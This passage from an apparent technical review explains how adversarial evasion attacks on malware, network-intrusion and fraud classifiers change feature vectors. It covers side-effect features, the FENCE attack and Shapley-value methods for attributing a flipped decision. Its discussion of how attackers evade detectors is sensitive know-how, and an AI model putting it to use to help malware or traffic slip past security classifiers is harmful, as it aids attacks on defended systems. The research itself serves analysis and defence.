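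The analyst also cannot tell from the vectors how many actions the attacker took. The attacker might have opened all 20 connections at once or 10 on each of two days. The analyst can report that three changes remain after removing the one that follows from a formula, and that a single action could have produced all three.

An attack on a feature vector doesn't alter an object, so the closest equivalent to an action is a step of the search, including any repairs that follow it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* allows changes to 42 features and repairs the vector after each change. The repair clips values to the range of the training data, rounds whole-number features and sorts each set of minimum, mean and maximum into ascending order.

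Reordering can turn one change into two. Suppose a connection's packets have a minimum length of 60 bytes, a mean of 100 and a maximum of 200, and the attack raises the minimum to 120. Sorting the three values gives a minimum of 100, a mean of 120 and a maximum of 200. The attack altered only the minimum, but the adversarial pair also differs in the mean.

### Features that change together

Two features can change together in many pairs without either affecting the other, because the attacker may choose to change both. For example, requesting larger pages changes a domain's bytes but not its registration age. Suppose an attack on 100 domains changes the bytes in 80, the age in 60 and both in 55. If the two changes were unrelated, about 48 domains would have both. The excess may only mean that some domains are so far from the decision boundary that the attacker has to change both features.

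An analyst can test whether two features are dependent by altering one through an action on the object and checking whether the other changes. If the object is unavailable, the analyst can look for a formula linking the two features in the code that computes them, or for a relation between them in unaltered data. A relation that appears only in adversarial pairs probably comes from the attack's strategy.

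Dependent features also don't always change together. If the numbers of hosts and connections both double, connections per host stays the same even though it depends on both. A table of features that often change together therefore describes which changes the attack usually makes together, but it cannot establish which features depend on each other.

### Side-effect features

Pierazzi and colleagues write an altered feature vector as x + δ* + η, where δ* is the change found by a search on the feature vector and η contains the side-effect features. These change only because the altered object must meet the conditions for a valid attack, such as keeping its function. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) applies the same idea to network traffic.

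An attack can have many indirect changes and no side-effect features. If the search already accounts for how adding connections raises the number of connections per host, the rise in that ratio is part of δ*, so the ratio is not a side-effect feature. The rise is still an indirect change if the attacker aimed at the number of connections.

Side-effect features can help or hinder the attacker because they are not chosen for their effect on the score. Their effect depends partly on how far δ* has already lowered the score. If δ* lowers it as far as the constraints on the vector allow, side effects cannot lower it further, because the final vector must satisfy the same constraints. If δ* barely crosses the decision boundary, side effects can push the object further into the benign region or back out of it.

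In their attack, Pierazzi and colleagues discarded pieces of code whose combined features indicated malware, even though each piece contained the benign feature they wanted. They also let each piece add at most one new permission, because early versions of the attack tended to add too many.

A side effect can change which action is best for the attacker. In a small example by Scano and colleagues, an attacker may take only one action against a linear classifier with three features. Hiding the second feature would by itself lower the score most, because that feature has the largest weight, but it also adds the third feature, which cancels the reduction. A different action lowers the score by 0.5, so it is the better choice.

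Papers differ on how much side effects matter in practice. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a refined set of Drebin features. Scano and colleagues argue that copying whole sections of code adds so many unplanned features that the attacks are far from optimal and often produce apps that cannot be built. Both could be right, since an attack can still fool the classifier when the app can be built. Even harmless side effects distort an explanation, because they count towards modification frequencies like any other change.

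Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on the vector is a necessary condition for a successful attack on the object. Suppose a series of alterations T succeeds, and let δ† = φ(T(z)) − x be its total effect on the vector, including side effects. This change flips the label, and it satisfies Ω, the constraints on vectors, because Ω must hold for every valid altered object. So δ† is a successful attack on the vector.

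The proof fails if Ω contains an accidental rule, such as mining can produce, because a real attack could break it.

According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, this framework explains why success rates for attacks on vectors systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real objects. The theorem supports this only for the best possible attack, because a particular search can miss attacks that exist. For example, the Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly worse than Chernikova and Oprea's constrained attack, even though it had more vectors to choose from.

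Pierazzi and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition. A successful change to the vector must exist, and for every change δ that satisfies Ω, the attacker must know valid alterations that produce exactly x + δ. The second requirement is stronger than existence needs, since one suitable alteration would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues include every δ because the attacker may not know how to produce one particular vector.

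Their proof assumes that the attacker can change each feature by any amount without changing the others, and then combines such changes. This is realistic for the pixels of an image, but not for a feature such as connections per host. If the condition holds only for some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those. Pierazzi and colleagues kept the concept of side-effect features and both conditions in an extended 2025 version of the paper.

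### FENCE: updating a family of features together

FENCE, an earlier attack that Chernikova and Oprea introduced in 2019 and revised in 2022, accounts for feature dependence during its search. It groups dependent features into families whose members must change together, and gives each family a representative feature. The attack changes the representative and calculates the other members from it.

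At each iteration, FENCE computes the gradient and selects the feature with the largest gradient value among those it may alter. If the feature has no family, the attack changes it and scales the change back if it exceeds the distance limit. For a feature that belongs to a family, the attack changes the representative first and then updates the rest of the family. When the result is too far from the original, it halves the step size and tries again. The search ends when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants or the attack reaches its iteration limit.

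The feature that FENCE selects can differ from the one it changes first. If the ratio of connections per host has the largest gradient, the attack changes the total number of connections (the representative) and then recalculates the ratio. Calling only one of these changes "direct" would leave out part of what happened, so a log should record both the selected feature and the representative.

The published algorithm changes the representative feature according to that feature's own gradient, which can point the wrong way. In the example classifier from the start of this reference, one more connection raises the score by 0.01 through the total but lowers it by 0.04 through connections per host. Leaving aside bytes and the HTML share, the net effect is −0.03, so the attacker should add connections, but following the gradient for the total alone would mean removing them. The matrix used by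 Scano and colleagues avoids this problem by adding up an action's effects on all the features before the attack selects an action.

The 89 features of Chernikova and Oprea's domain classifier came from seven families, and they judged that an attacker could alter 31 of them.

| Group | Features the attacker can alter | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 2 | Total connections, average per host |
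| Bytes | 5 | Bytes received and sent; average, minimum and maximum ratio of received to sent |
| HTTP method | 5 | Numbers of GET and POST requests; average, minimum and maximum ratio between them |
| Result code | 8 | Number and share of connections with each type of result code |
| Independent | 11 | Registration age, domain length and others |

The impossible vector that the Carlini–Wagner attack produced for this classifier broke dependences in two of the families:

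| Feature | Original | Altered | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections | 15 | 233.56 | 233.56 |
| Average connections per host | 15 | 59.94 | 233.56 |
| Average byte ratio | 8.27 | 204.01 | 204.01 |
| Maximum byte ratio | 8.27 | 240.02 | 204.01 |
| Minimum byte ratio | 8.27 | 119.12 | 204.01 |

The byte ratio is bytes received divided by bytes sent, calculated for each host. With only one host, the ratio's average, minimum and maximum must be equal. The attack changed five of the listed features, but a consistent version would make only two separate changes, one to the number of connections and one to the byte ratio.

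Chernikova and Oprea repaired such vectors by keeping the value of each family's representative and recalculating the dependent features. After the repair, 2 successes in 412 remained, or about 0.5 percent, although the paper reports 0.005 percent. The researchers tested only this repair, and the choice of value to keep could matter. In the table, keeping the average would reduce the connections to 59.94 instead of raising the average to 233.56.

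FENCE itself produced more consistent vectors. In one of them, received bytes rose from 32.32 to 43,653.50 and sent bytes from 2.0 to 2,702.62. Both increased about 1,350-fold, so the average byte ratio stayed at 16.15. A list of altered features would omit the ratio, although it depends on the two features that changed most. Registration age rose from 349 to 3,616 in the same attack. It belongs to no family and no formula links it to bytes, so it changed along with the byte counts because the attack selected both for modification.

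The vector respects the formula for the ratio but may not describe real traffic. Chernikova and Oprea had only the features of this dataset, not the traffic logs, so they could not build the altered traffic. They assumed the attacker can add events to the log but cannot change existing ones. Their list of modified features does not include the number of connections, so the bytes seem to have risen without a new connection. The byte and connection features belong to separate families, and the attack did not make them change together.

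The attack may also omit a relation for registration age. Chernikova and Oprea note that an attacker would have to register a domain and wait for it to age, and that FENCE can exclude the feature if this costs too much. But the time since the last registration update also grows during the wait, unless the owner updates the registration. FENCE treats both ages as independent features, so a family can leave out features that the same real action changes. In the domain example, opening connections changes features from three of the families: connections, bytes and content type.

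### What the FENCE counts measure

FENCE changed about four features per domain, while the Carlini–Wagner attack changed nearly all of them. One reason is that FENCE respects feature dependence. Another is that Carlini–Wagner can change every feature at once, whereas FENCE changes one feature or family at a time and stops as soon as the label changes.

Chernikova and Oprea also counted how often the attack updated each feature. The attack updated received bytes, the representative of the bytes family, more than 350 times. They explain that a representative's count reflects the combined importance of its family, while the count for a feature without a family, such as registration age, reflects only that feature's importance.

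Suppose the attack selects each of the five features in the bytes family 70 times and registration age 100 times. Received bytes, which represents the family, then has 350 updates and appears far more important than registration age, although the attack selected it less often. A high count may therefore reflect selections across a whole family rather than of one feature. The algorithm adds to the imbalance because it removes a feature without a family from the list of candidates after one update, but can update a representative again whenever it selects another member of the family.

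The total also does not show how many domains changed, since 350 updates could be one in each of 350 domains or five in each of 70. A useful table would give, for each feature, how often the attack selected it, how often its value changed, and how often its family changed.

How often an attack selects a feature is weak evidence that evasion required changing that feature. When Chernikova and Oprea chose the features at random instead of by gradient, the attack succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent for the full method. When they also chose the size of each change at random, success fell to 57 percent. On this classifier, changing the features by suitable amounts mattered more than choosing the best features.

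### From one action to many totals

Chernikova and Oprea's second experiment comes closer to tracing feature changes to an action, because they worked out which connections the attacker would have to add. They used recordings of a botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control, and classified machines by their traffic over fixed periods. The classifier had 756 features, which gave totals, minimums and maximums for the traffic on each of 17 ports, the numbers that identify types of network service. The features for each port formed a family. The attacker could alter 432 of the 756 features.

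In one example, the attack added 12 connections on port 443, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, or 112,404 bytes per connection and about 1.35 million in total. These connections always raise the port's totals for connections, packets, bytes and duration. But the maximum number of bytes per connection changes only if every earlier connection on the port sent fewer than 112,404 bytes, and the minimum changes only if every earlier one sent more. The same 12 connections can change different features on different machines.

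The number of families that changed also depended on the distance limit. The attack altered up to three ports on average at lower limits but only one at limits above 12, because a higher limit let it add enough traffic to a single port to change the label. A count of altered families should therefore be reported with the distance limit, just as a count of features should.

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) studied card payments at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Their classifier used engineered features, including totals over time such as the amount spent on a card in the last hour. A fraudster can alter a payment's amount, time or card directly, but can change these totals only indirectly. The researchers therefore changed the payment first and then updated the features to match.

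The change in a sum can be calculated exactly. If a card's payments over the last hour total 1,200, including a current payment of 100, and the fraudster reduces that payment to 50, the total falls to 1,150. If there were 12 payments, the average falls from 100 to about 95.83, while the count stays at 12. Features calculated from the average, such as a score for how unusual the amount is for that card, also change.

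Changing the time of a payment is more complicated because it can alter which other payments fall within the hour. Switching to another card changes the card details and resets the count of recent payments to 1, so a fraudster can alter a large part of the feature vector with this one action.

Working backwards from a total to the payments behind it is much harder than calculating the total from the payments. Melo and colleagues explain that an attack on the feature vector could raise the number of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12. To produce that count, someone would have to move other payments into the period, which would also change the totals for other groups that include them. An attack on the original payment avoids this problem because every total is calculated from existing records.

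Melo and colleagues also assigned costs to the fraudster's actions rather than to the resulting feature changes. On their scale from 0 to 100, switching cards has a cost of 49, no matter how many features it alters, and changing the amount has a cost of up to 26. This avoids counting the same action more than once, which can happen when each feature change has its own cost.

Recalculating every total was too slow, so they estimated some of them. For totals over many payments, they looked up the average value at the new time. For totals over few payments, they trained a model to predict the effect of moving the payment, and discarded features that it predicted badly. These estimates are practical for training a classifier but can introduce small errors that look like indirect changes. An analyst explaining a single attack should recompute the totals exactly.

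The action may also change the features of payments outside the adversarial pair. If the cardholder makes a genuine payment half an hour after the fraudster's, the genuine payment's total for the last hour is 50 lower than it would have been, although nobody altered that payment. To trace the action's full effect, the analyst has to recompute the features of every later payment whose time window includes the altered one.

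## Attributing the flipped decision to the features that changed

Tracing an action through the features shows which features changed, but not which of those changes let the object evade the classifier. In the domain example, the 20 new connections changed four features, and the score fell from +0.6 to −0.4. Because the classifier is linear, each feature's effect on the score is its scaled change times its weight.

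| Feature | Scaled change | Weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Connections | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Connections per host | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Share of connections returning HTML | +2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −1.0 |

The HTML share had the largest scaled change but accounts for only a fifth of the fall in the score. Connections per host changed half as much and accounts for four-fifths. The rise in connections added 0.2 to the score, so it worked against the attacker, like the changes that Amich and Eshete counted.

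### Restoring one change or applying it alone

In a non-linear classifier, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so no fixed set of weights gives the answer. An analyst can instead run the classifier on mixtures of x and x′. There are two simple tests:

- restore one: f(x′) − f(x′ with feature j back at its old value)
- apply one: f(x with feature j at its new value) − f(x)

Methods for explaining ordinary predictions also differ in whether they remove or include each feature individually. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts them partly by this difference.

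For the linear domain classifier, both tests reproduce the effects in the table, and in both, connections per host is the only feature that flips the label by itself. Restoring it raises the score from −0.4 to +0.4, so the classifier labels the domain malicious again. Applying only the change in connections per host lowers the score from +0.6 to −0.2.

The tests can disagree when features interact. Consider two classifiers that use only bytes and the HTML share, and output 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. One labels a domain benign only if it has at least 12,000 bytes and an HTML share of at least 0.3. The other labels a domain benign if it meets either condition.

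| Bytes | HTML share | Output if both are needed | Output if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (old) | 0.10 (old) | 1 | 1 |
| 14,000 (new) | 0.10 (old) | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 (old) | 0.50 (new) | 1 | 0 |
| 14,000 (new) | 0.50 (new) | 0 | 0 |

When flipping the decision takes both changes, applying either one alone has no effect, but restoring either feature undoes the attack. The effects of applying each change alone add up to 0 and the effects of restoring each feature alone add up to −2, although the output fell by 1. When either change is enough, the two sums swap. Restoring either feature alone then has no effect, so an analyst who only restored features would conclude that none of them mattered. This can easily happen with attacks that go well past the decision boundary, because the remaining changes still flip the label after any one is undone.

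### Shapley values with the original input as the baseline

The Shapley value avoids choosing between the two tests by averaging over every order in which the changes could happen. Let C be the set of changed features, m their number, and v(S) the classifier's output when the features in S have their new values and all others have their old ones. The attribution for feature j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

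where the sum runs over every set S of changed features that leaves out j. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this method Baseline Shapley. (They write x for the input to explain and x′ for the baseline, the reverse of the notation here.)

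In any single order, the output starts at f(x) and ends at f(x′), so the steps between them add up to the difference. Averaging over orders preserves this sum:

Σ φ_j = f(x′) − f(x).

If the classifier's decision flips only when both features change, whichever change comes second gets the full −1. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so each has an attribution of −1/2. If either change is enough to flip the decision, whichever comes first gets the −1, and the attributions are again −1/2 each. An analyst therefore cannot tell from Shapley values whether the attacker needed both changes or only one. The two simple tests distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to report them alongside the Shapley values. The interaction formula used earlier for actions also distinguishes them. It gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 if both changes are necessary and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1 if either is enough.

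Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only attribution method with a particular set of properties. One is that changing a feature's units doesn't change its attribution, so it doesn't matter whether a log records bytes or kilobytes. Another is that a feature the model doesn't use gets an attribution of zero.

The paper compares Baseline Shapley with integrated gradients, which moves all the features from old to new together in a straight line and adds up each feature's effect along the way. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and they rise from (0, 0) to (5, 1), integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to the second input, because it is the smaller one throughout the rise. Baseline Shapley's formula gives 1/2 to each. The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which would be right only if an absent input were left out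 of the comparison instead of set to its baseline value of zero. Integrated gradients needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees.

The number of mixtures doubles with each changed feature. Four changes need 16 runs of the classifier, but 30 need more than a billion. Exact values are practical for attacks that change few features, such as FENCE. For attacks that change nearly every feature, analysts have to estimate the values from a sample of mixtures. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of 26 explanation methods, calls the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, but notes that it is slow and can be hard for users to interpret.

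Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, applied Shapley values to attacks on image classifiers, with each altered pixel as a player. They also froze some regions of the image and reran the attack on the others, to measure how much being able to alter each region reduced the size of the change the attack needed. Rerunning the attack helps explain an attacker's options, because an attacker who could not alter one feature would probably alter the rest differently, whereas the restore-one test keeps the other changes as they were. The important regions were similar for attacks that minimised L2 and L-infinity distance, even though the changes looked very different.

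### Mixtures that no object can have

Of the 16 mixtures in the domain example, 8 combine the new number of connections with the old number per host, or the reverse. One of them has 40 connections, 2 hosts and 10 connections per host, a combination that no traffic log can have. The restore-one and apply-one tests also use such mixtures.

Similar combinations occur in other data. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, note that Shapley calculations on census records can pair "never married" with "husband". Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, describe a 35-year-old loan applicant whose life stage becomes "older", although age determines life stage in that dataset.

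The difficulty is that nothing in the training data determines what a classifier does with impossible inputs. Suppose a second domain classifier ignores the column for connections per host and divides connections by hosts itself. It gives every possible domain exactly the same score as the original classifier. But the attributions differ:

| Classifier | Connections | Connections per host |
|---|---|---|
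| Reads the ratio from its column | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Calculates the ratio itself | −0.6 | 0 |

An analyst would conclude that the rise in connections hindered the attack on one classifier and was the most important part of the attack on the other, even though no test on real traffic could distinguish the two classifiers.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an explanation method runs the classifier only on inputs that satisfy a stated set of rules, then two classifiers that agree on all those inputs get the same explanation. If even one run on a rule-breaking input affects the explanation, agreement on the valid inputs no longer guarantees matching explanations.

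Lee and colleagues measured how often the problem arises by counting the combinations of features for which a standard Shapley calculation broke at least one rule. On real datasets, the average was 64 to 74 percent with basic rules, depending on how the calculation sampled combinations. On some of these datasets, it rose to 82 to 93 percent when they added rules about which original database records a row could come from. The figure depends partly on how many rules the researchers check, as violation rates for attacks do.

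They also built a classifier to show the effect on attributions. For every possible applicant, its output depended only on whether the person was over 50. For impossible combinations of age and life stage, it added an amount that depended on life stage. Kernel SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, used impossible combinations 31.8 percent of the time. The larger the added amount, the more often Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age. A version that used only possible combinations always ranked age first. Impossible inputs can therefore distort a ranking, but whether the distorted ranking is wrong depends on what the explanation is for, because the classifier did respond to life stage when the combination was impossible.

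### Using only combinations that occur in the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed filling in the missing features with values that fit the known ones. For an adversarial vector x′, the output for a set of known features S becomes

v(S) = average of f(X) over objects with X_S = x′_S.

If the known features include 40 connections and 2 hosts, the missing ratio of connections to hosts must be 20. Statistical relations also affect the missing values, so a domain with many connections will usually get many bytes.

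Aas and colleagues tested several ways to estimate these averages on simulated data. With ten dependent, heavy-tailed features, Kernel SHAP's usual assumption of independence led to an average error of 1.18 per attribution, which their best method reduced to 0.20. For correlated bell-shaped features, the independent version was worse than the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. However, the researchers treated the conditional Shapley values as the true ones, so the experiment shows that their methods estimate those values well, but not that those are the right values to use.

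The main drawback of the conditional method is that it can credit a feature the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two binary features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 1/2. Knowing the second feature reveals the first, so the conditional method credits each with 1/4. If the missing feature instead varies independently, the first gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. In Sundararajan and Najmi's experiment with diabetes records, a linear model ignored seven of ten features, but the conditional method gave all seven non-zero attributions.

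Correlation can also give a feature credit for having an unexpected value. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) works out the conditional values for the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, its formula attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ when the features are independent, but −1.2 and 1.4 when their correlation is 0.8. The first feature is at its overall average, but 0 is low for an object whose second feature is 1. Such attributions carry information about how unusual the object is, but they are hard to read as the effect of a change.

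The averages are also hard to estimate, particularly for adversarial inputs, which often lie far from the training data, where there are few records to estimate from. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other record shares any feature value with the input, calculating directly from the data gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does, because any one feature identifies the input completely. Smoothing over nearby records helps, but the result depends on how much smoothing the analyst applies. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using pretrained models for the estimates. It calls the conditional version standard, whereas Frye and colleagues used "standard" in 2019 for filling in features independently. A study that reports "Shapley values" therefore needs to specify which version it used.

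Conditional values also start from the average output over the reference data, so they add up to f(x′) minus that average rather than f(x′) − f(x). To explain the change, an analyst would have to calculate attributions for x and x′ separately and subtract those for x from those for x′.

A theoretical comparison suggests that the Shapley value's averaging does not always help when measurements depend on each other. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) examines how to tell whether one of two sensors is under attack. When the readings had a bell-shaped distribution, a test based on the Shapley value was provably worse than a test that used the sensor's value alone in some cases of strong negative correlation, but it was better in some cases of strong positive correlation.

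Exact rules avoid the need to estimate a whole distribution. Lee and colleagues' method excludes combinations that break a rule and leaves the rest unchanged. In their controlled experiment, none of the combinations it produced were impossible, compared with 4.8 percent for the conditional method. In the domain example, it would set connections and connections per host to their new values together whenever either changes, since the number of hosts stays at two. Each would then get half of their joint effect, or −0.3. Only 8 of the 16 mixtures would be distinct, which also reduces computing time.

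The results depend on the quality of the rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that accidental rules carry over into the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues use a similar approach for network data, for example recalculating a packet-length range as the maximum minus the minimum. With Kernel SHAP, they repair the mixtures before passing them to the classifier, but for decision trees they only replace the background data, which does not guarantee valid mixtures.

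### Treating features as inputs to a program

Janzing and colleagues defend the mixtures. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The true features may depend on each other, but anyone running the model can enter any numbers. They argue that to find out which inputs cause the output, one should set some of them and let the others vary as usual, without adjusting them to match the ones that were set. On this view, testing the model on an impossible mixture is legitimate, just as an engineer might test a circuit with a combination of voltages that never occurs in use.

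The two domain classifiers should then have different explanations despite their identical scores, because one program reads the ratio's column and the other doesn't. The drawback is that the explanation describes the program, including its behaviour on inputs that no attacker can produce.

Which view fits best depends on how the attack worked. In a feature-space attack that sets each feature freely, the attacker chooses the inputs one by one and could have mixed old and new values, so baseline Shapley is a natural choice. In an attack on the object, no attacker could have combined 40 connections with the old ratio, so crediting the two features separately compares the attack with alternatives that the attacker never had.

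### Following cause and effect

Frye and colleagues keep the conditional averages but drop the requirement to weight every order equally:

φ_j = Σ w(π) × [v(j and the features before it) − v(the features before it)],

where π is an order and the weights w(π) add up to 1. The attributions still add up to the total, whatever the weights. To favour root causes, the analyst uses only orders in which each known cause comes before its effects. An effect then gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known. The reverse orders favour immediate causes.

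The results are called asymmetric Shapley values because two features that carry the same information can now get different credit. Ordinary Shapley values must give them equal credit. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), which develops faster ways to compute the asymmetric version, describes this as a reason ordinary values can fail to distinguish a feature from another that it determines. In Frye and colleagues' experiment on census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary attribution for predicted income but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

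In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead change how the missing features respond. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. They can then split each attribution into a direct part, from the model using the feature, and an indirect part, through the other features it influences.

Suppose a classifier uses only bytes, with a weight of −1 per standard deviation, and each extra standard deviation of connections adds 0.9 standard deviations of bytes on average. A domain starts at the average for both features, and then both rise by one standard deviation.

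| Method | Connections | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent filling | 0 | −1 |
| Conditional, or causal with all orders | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Causal, connections first | −0.9 | −0.1 |

If bytes influenced connections instead, the causal method would assign all the credit to bytes. The conditional method would still assign −0.45 to connections, because correlation has no direction.

Causal methods also need information that the data may not contain. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, offers asymmetric and causal values, but the user must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also specify where an unmeasured cause may influence several features.

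A mistaken order can shift credit between features even when they do not influence each other. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, the ordinary Shapley values are 1/4 each. Declaring that the first feature comes before the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, even though the first has no influence on the second. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the symmetric and asymmetric versions coincide if the calculation treats features as independent. This is true for a linear model, but the example shows that it fails when features interact.

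For the original linear domain classifier, bytes and the HTML share get −0.2 each under every method, if the calculation treats them as separate from connections and connections per host. The methods divide the credit between those last two features as follows:

| Method | Connections | Connections per host | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Exact rule, applied in both directions | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
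| Causal, all orders | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Causal, connections first | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The causal version with all orders still includes an impossible mixture of feature values, because half the orders set the ratio before the connections. Setting the connections first avoids this and matches what the attacker did, but it hides that this classifier uses the ratio. Depending on the method, the rise in connections can count as harmful to the attack, helpful to it, or decisive.

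### Credit for families and actions

By all four methods, the two features together lowered the score by 0.6. An analyst can therefore give one attribution to the whole feature family instead of dividing it between the features, since the division depends on the method.

Aas and colleagues do something similar by grouping correlated features and adding up the attributions in each group. They tried this on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. Grouping did not remove the disagreement, because adding up attributions afterward does not change the mixtures used to calculate them.

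The alternative is to treat the family as a single player, so that all its members take their new values at once and no mixture splits the family. The two approaches can give different attributions. Suppose three changes are all necessary to flip the label, and two of them belong to one family. Each change has an attribution of −1/3, so the family's total is −2/3. As a single player, the family is one of two necessary changes and gets −1/2. Wang and colleagues measure how strongly a group's members interact by taking the difference between the group's attribution as a single player and the sum of its members' attributions.

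Groups based on correlation also may not match the families of features linked by formulas. If the number of hosts varies a lot, connections per host may correlate only weakly with the number of connections, and a clustering program could put the two features in different groups.

If the analyst can repeat the attacker's actions on the object, the players can be the actions instead of the features. The value of a set of actions is then the classifier's output on the object after only those actions. Every input in the calculation comes from a real object, so the analyst avoids impossible combinations of feature values and doesn't need to estimate a distribution or draw a causal graph.

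Take again the attacker who both opens more connections and confines the malware to one host. The original linear classifier gives these scores:

| Actions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.6 |
| More connections only | −0.4 |
| One host only | −0.2 |
| Both | −2.0 |

Opening connections lowers the score by 1.0 if it comes first and by 1.8 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, −1.4. Moving to one host lowers the score by 0.8 if it comes first and by 1.6 if it comes second, so its attribution is −1.2. The two attributions sum to −2.6, the full change in the score. Either action would have been enough to evade the classifier, which we can tell from the apply-one test but not from the attributions alone.

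Some actions work only after others. For example, an attacker must add a wrapper to an app before hiding calls behind it. Asymmetric Shapley values suit this case well because they let the analyst leave out orders that would break the app. This restriction comes from how the actions work, so it is easier to justify than an assumed causal order among features.

Assigning credit to actions requires the original object, a way to replay each action, and up to 2^k altered objects for k actions. It also gives no information about features when the attacker took only one action. In the original domain example, opening 20 connections gets the whole −1.0, and the analyst still needs a feature-level method to learn that the classifier responded mainly to connections per host.

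## Whether explanations identify the features an attack changed

Restoring changes one at a time requires the original vector x. An analyst investigating a suspicious file or domain often has only x′, the classifier and an explainer such as LIME or SHAP. The explainer ranks features by how much they contributed to the label, and the analyst may hope that the attacker modified the top-ranked ones. Researchers can test this with simulated attacks, where they know which features changed.

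### Measuring the overlap

Let M be the set of modified features and E the set of e features with the largest attributions. There are three common measures:

- top-e precision = |E ∩ M| / e
- top-e recall = |E ∩ M| / |M|
- mean rank = the average position of the modified features in the ranking, where 1 is the top

Precision, recall and mean rank all need a comparison with chance. Suppose there are 100 features, the attack modified 4 of them, and the explainer reports its top 5. A random ranking has an average precision of 4 percent, an average recall of 5 percent and a mean rank of 50.5. A perfect ranking has a recall of 100 percent and a mean rank of 2.5, but its precision is only 80 percent because one of the five reported features must be unmodified. If an attack such as FGSM modifies 95 of the 100 features, even a random ranking has an average precision of 95 percent, so the test can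 barely distinguish a good explainer from a random one.

One way to avoid this problem is to limit what the attack can modify. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an early study of images, confined the attack to a chosen region and measured how many of the pixels in the explanation lay inside that region.

A correct explanation can still fail the test. Suppose a domain has 10,000 bytes, 30 connections from 2 hosts and an HTML share of 0.10, so the example classifier gives it a score of +0.3. The attacker makes the malware request larger pages, which raises the bytes to 18,000 and changes nothing else. The score falls to −0.1. Measured from zero, the contributions to the new score are:

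| Feature | Contribution before | Contribution after | Modified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections per host | −1.2 | −1.2 | No |
| Bytes | −0.5 | −0.9 | Yes |
| Connections | +0.3 | +0.3 | No |
| Share of connections returning HTML | −0.05 | −0.05 | No |

The explanation ranks connections per host first because that feature contributes most to the low score. However, the attacker didn't change that feature, and the score fell because of the change in bytes. The explanation is exactly right about this linear classifier, but its top-1 precision is zero. Shapley values with the original input x as the baseline would assign zero to the unmodified features, but an analyst who has x can find the modified features by subtraction, without an explainer.

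### Perturbation precision and perturbation error

In 2021, Amich and Eshete studied a related question, whether the features modified in a successful attack point towards the wrong label. They tested eight models on three datasets. Five models used CuckooTrace, a collection of 40,000 Windows programs with 1,549 features that record whether a program, when run, made certain system calls, accessed certain files or loaded certain libraries. Two used EMBER, which has 2,351 features computed from Windows programs without running them. The last classified handwritten digits from MNIST.

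The attacks were simple, and the attacker knew the features but not the model. On CuckooTrace, the attack could only add features, changing a 0 to a 1, and it stopped once the classifier labelled the malware benign. On EMBER, it kept each feature within its allowed range, and on MNIST, it added noise to the image background.

The researchers then explained the new predictions, using LIME for the malware models and SHAP for MNIST. An explainer gives each feature a weight for each class. A positive weight means that the feature points towards the class, a negative one that it points away, and zero that it is neutral. For an altered input x′, they define

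perturbation precision = ½ × (A + B)
perturbation error = C,

where A, B and C are shares of the modified features:

- A: the share that points towards a wrong class, averaged over all wrong classes
- B: the share that points away from the true class
- C: the share that points towards the true class

A malware detector has only two classes, and a feature that points away from "malicious" normally points towards "benign". Perturbation precision is then simply the share of modified features that point towards "benign". (It differs from top-e precision, which is a share of the top-ranked features.)

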